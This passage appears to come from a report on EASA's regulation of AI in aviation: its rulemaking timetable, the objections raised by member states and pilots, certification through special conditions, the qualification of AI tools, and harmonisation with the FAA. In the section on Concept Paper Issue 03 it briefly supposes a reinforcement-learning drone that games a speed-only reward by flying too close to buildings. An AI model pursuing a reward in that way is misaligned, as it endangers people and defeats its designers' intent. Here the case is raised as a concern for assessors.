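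| Country | Concern | EASA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Workload of national authorities, and training for their inspectors | The current focus is on design, not on national authorities; later extensions may require training |
| Cyprus | Rules might be outdated by 2027 | EASA is trying to speed up the process and uses special conditions for current technology |
| France | Scope of the AI Act and possible changes to the Basic Regulation | Aviation-specific rules are meant to spare industry from complying with the broader Act |
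| Austria | What EASA expects of authorities in domains without guidance | Nothing until lawmakers extend Article 108 to more domains; EASA would then consult the authorities |

The replies to Spain and Austria are already dated, because both depended on the AI Act's link to aviation staying narrow and the Digital Omnibus widened it in July 2026. National authorities do much of the oversight in the added domains, so it now matters more who will train their inspectors. The reply to Cyprus helps only companies that already have a project before EASA.

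### Companies and pilots

The companies that commented in Halldale were fairly positive. CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, described the proposal as a high-level framework that does not depend on a particular technology. It noted that applicants would have to assess risks before seeking authorisation and throughout the system's life. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 systems for now. He said EASA did not expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035.

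The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, was much more critical. It wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. This conflicts with the proposal's scope, because a Level 2 system can make decisions automatically while a person supervises it. EASA responds by requiring human oversight and limiting the criticality of the systems it allows. Those measures reduce the danger but do not resolve the ECA's objection to delegating decisions at all.

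The two sides are closer on technical standards. The ECA wants AI regulated as strictly as any other aviation system and rejects "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. It also worries that a system might output a made-up answer in conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD). EASA says its proposals address unintended behaviour, uncertain outputs and data from outside the intended domain, and that users must be able to understand a system's limits. The two sides still disagree about how much explanation is enough. A developer can show when a neural network is reliable without being able to explain every step of its calculation, and that might satisfy EASA but not the ECA.

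The ECA also asks for control over the data that pilots generate. It wants pilots' collective consent before anyone uses the data, a ban on using the data to punish pilots or for manufacturers' commercial gain, and collective compensation where an AI system built on the data brings continuing value. EASA's published remarks cover data quality, bias and the handling of personal information, but not who may profit from a pilot's flight records.

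## From general specifications to rules for each aviation domain

EASA needs a second NPA to make the general specifications in NPA 2025-07 binding by connecting them to the rules for each aviation domain, such as aircraft design, air operations, air traffic management, drones and aerodromes. AIN reported in November 2025 that the agency intended to issue the second NPA in 2026.

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* (2026) includes only an EASA decision, in 2027, for the general specifications and their AMC and GM, with no opinion or Commission act. The plan introduces binding law with the domain-specific work.

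The choice between binding rules and guidance also matters under the AI Act, because specifications and guidance alone would never trigger the duty to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In November 2025, EASA told member states that it would amend each domain's regulation, but "mostly via guidance materials". EASA also expects to issue fewer opinions because of its new priority on simplification. The binding amendments will therefore probably be short, with most of the detail in texts that EASA can adopt alone.

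### Initial airworthiness as an example

Suppose a manufacturer wants EASA to approve a new small aeroplane with the landing aid described earlier, in which a neural network finds the runway in a camera image. Regulation 748/2012, the first regulation listed in EASA's terms of reference, governs the approval of aircraft designs. Under this regulation, EASA draws up a certification basis for each new design, which sets out the specifications the design has to meet. For a small aeroplane, most of these specifications come from CS-23, EASA's certification specifications for that class.

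EASA has not published its proposed change, but there are two obvious ways to make it:

- **Through the regulation.** The Commission could require the certification basis to include the AI specifications whenever a design contains an AI-based system. EASA would draft the change in an opinion, and the Commission would adopt it under Article 17 or 19 of the Basic Regulation.
- **Through the certification specifications.** EASA could add a reference to the AI specifications to CS-23 by its own decision. The reference would bind a manufacturer through the certification basis for its design.

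In either case, the manufacturer would need the evidence about data and training that the general specifications call for, and would also have to show that the trained network still works properly as part of an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what EASA asks for on this point in its concept papers, and the domain rules will probably include something similar.

Engineers train a network on powerful computers, but in flight it runs on a much smaller one. To make it fit, they might round its weights, which could shift where it places the runway edge. The manufacturer has to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If the manufacturer later replaces the processor, it has to work out which evidence it must produce again, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

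EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new images than on its training images. The share of code that the tests run, a common measure for ordinary software, is of little use here. Every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test image can produce a score of 100%. The manufacturer also cannot claim a lower assurance level on the grounds that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

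In other domains, the regulated company may not have designed the system. For example, an aerodrome that buys a camera system to detect runway debris has no access to the training images. The domain rule would have to specify what the supplier must prove, what the aerodrome must check on site, and which authority reviews each part.

### The timetable and its delays

EASA's plan for 2026 contains these dates:

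| Work | Consultation | EASA opinion | Commission act | EASA decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General specifications | Q4 2025 | None | None | 2027 |
| General AMC and GM | Q3 2025 | None | None | 2027 |
| Rules for the original Article 108 domains | Q1 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Rules for the other domains | Q4 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | None |

The general specifications came out on time in November 2025, together with the AMC and GM, which were slightly late. The second NPA was due in the first quarter of 2026 but did not appear. On 10 September, AVweb reported that it was still to come and that EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first NPA. As of early December, there is no sign that EASA has published the second NPA.

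EASA therefore cannot issue the opinion in 2026 as planned, because the consultation has to come first. The Commission act planned for 2027 is also doubtful. The dates of earlier rule changes in the same plan show how long the later steps can take. A change to the rules on collision-avoidance equipment took 13 months from NPA to opinion and another nine months to a Commission regulation. For electric and hybrid propulsion, the same steps took 30 and seven months.

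If EASA published the second NPA in January 2027 and matched the faster of those examples, the Commission would adopt the rules around November 2028, and any transition period would follow. A short amendment might be adopted sooner, but aviation is likely to miss the August 2028 date that the lawmakers set for machinery.

Lawmakers widened the legal duty in July 2026, so EASA has less reason to handle the last two rows of the table separately. It could now consult on all the domains together, though it has not announced this. In its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025), EASA expected to complete a full revision of the plan towards the end of 2026, for use from 2027, so new dates may come soon.

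### Approval before the rules arrive

Companies do not have to wait for the domain rules, because EASA can set special conditions for a project or use a certification review item, a document that records how EASA and an applicant have settled a particular question. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, wrote in September 2025 that EASA had already done this for several aircraft and equipment manufacturers, basing the requirements on the objectives in its concept papers.

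At first, the agency accepts only offline supervised learning through this route and excludes machine-learning components at design assurance levels A and B. These are the strictest of the five levels and apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A network that only advises a pilot can qualify if the crew could cope with its errors, but one that lands the aircraft by itself would normally be too critical.

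The Swiss company Daedalean tried this route early. By its own account, it applied in December 2021 for approval of a system that detects other aircraft with cameras. EASA issued a certification review item in April 2022, and the company planned to have this system and its visual landing guidance certified in 2023. Dubois's undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun warnings as the likely first application within the following 12 months, and traffic detection as the next.

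Soudain's October 2024 statement about a Level 1 certification in 2025 is one of these forecasts. As Dubois reported it, Soudain was describing what the framework allowed, not promising that a product would be ready. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

No public report of such an approval had appeared by early December 2026. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA listed guidance, research and the NPA among its recent work, but no certified system. It described AI assistance for aircrew as "already being explored". EASA could have approved a system without publicity. Soudain may well have been right about the framework, but the first certification seems to have come later than 2025, if at all.

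### AI tools that never fly

Special conditions apply to a product's design, but many AI applications are tools that companies use in their work, such as software that sorts maintenance records or drafts certification documents. Aviation authorities have long required companies to "qualify" some conventional tools, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its job.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA proposed a test for whether an AI-based tool needs qualification. The tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA wants each domain to have its own risk-based filter for this decision, which adds to the work on the second NPA. The paper is a contribution to international discussion, so the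 test is not yet a rule.

An engineer might use a language model to find the requirements that apply to a new design. The model goes through 400 requirements, marks 60 as relevant and drafts a response to each. The engineer checks all 60 responses carefully, but this doesn't show whether the model wrongly excluded any of the other 340. Under EASA's test, the tool would need qualification unless someone also checked those 340, which would remove much of the benefit of using it.

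The test also depends on how well people check the tool's output. In the same paper, EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much. An inspector who has seen a tool give the right answer 500 times may only glance at the next one. The procedure would still include independent verification, but the organisation would be relying on the tool. A domain rule could require evidence that reviewers find errors, for instance from tests that occasionally insert known mistakes into the output.

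### Concept Paper Issue 03 and advanced automation

EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the 2023 roadmap and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may supervise from elsewhere or not be present.

Reinforcement learning does not fit easily with requirements written for supervised learning. An assessor can inspect the labelled examples behind a supervised model, but a reinforcement learning system produces much of its own data, often in a simulator, and the data change as its behaviour changes. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the simulator is realistic and whether the reward encourages the right behaviour. For example, a drone rewarded only for arriving quickly might learn to fly too close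 to buildings.

The reasoning of symbolic AI is usually easier to follow because its rules are explicit. The main danger is that a rule is missing or that two rules conflict in an unusual situation.

EASA has not committed to including any of this in RMT.0742. Both the terms of reference and the EASA plan for 2026 base the task on Issue 02, which covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In September, EASA described Issue 03 as support for "future rulemaking activities", without naming a task. To add Level 3 to RMT.0742, EASA could revise the terms of reference, as it has done twice for its task on new forms of air mobility.

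Leaving Level 3 for later makes sense because Level 3 would raise the question of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, and the domain rules for simpler systems are already late. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, which binding rules would need to answer.

### The industry standard ED-324

EASA's specifications set objectives, but developers also need to know which methods will satisfy them. Werner notes that no regulatory guidelines currently cover the tools and methods to use. The standard ED-324 should fill part of this gap. EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE International's group G-34 have been preparing it in a joint committee since 2019. SAE, a standards body based in the United States, will publish it under the number ARP6983.

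Its publication date has moved several times. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. At a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a date of June 2026. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the draft was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

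The title has also changed, from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" in the consultation draft to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. Reports with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so companies that want to use reinforcement learning will have to wait longer for an industry method.

EASA can recognise the finished standard in an AMC, as it does with ED-12C for conventional airborne software. If the committee meets its current target, EASA will have the standard in time for its decision on the general AMC in 2027. A further delay would force the agency to postpone the AMC, issue it without referring to the standard, or rely on its own guidance for longer. Because of earlier delays, companies had to comment on NPA 2025-07 without seeing the final standard.

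### Acceptance by the FAA

A manufacturer that sells aircraft in Europe and the United States wants EASA and the FAA to accept the same evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's approach as "standards-first" and the FAA's as "applications-first". The FAA uses its existing certification process where possible and settles each project's new questions in issue papers, much as EASA uses certification review items.

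An early example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose a function at design assurance level D, the second lowest, so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without much safety risk. They agreed on how to show compliance and recorded the method in an approved issue paper that covers several equipment standards.

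That agreement does not oblige EASA to accept the method. EASA may also ask about matters the FAA did not raise, such as the ethics requirements EASA has developed partly in response to the AI Act. An American company might then have to produce more evidence for the European market. Daedalean already had to deal with both processes, since it received an FAA issue paper and an EASA certification review item in the same month.

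The two authorities agree that the first approvals should be limited to models that do not change after deployment. ED-324/ARP6983 could bring them closer if both recognise it without many additional conditions. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that they agreed in June 2026 to harmonise approval pathways for advanced aviation technologies and speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. Their leaders will review progress regularly, but the reported commitments do not include accepting each other's findings on machine learning.
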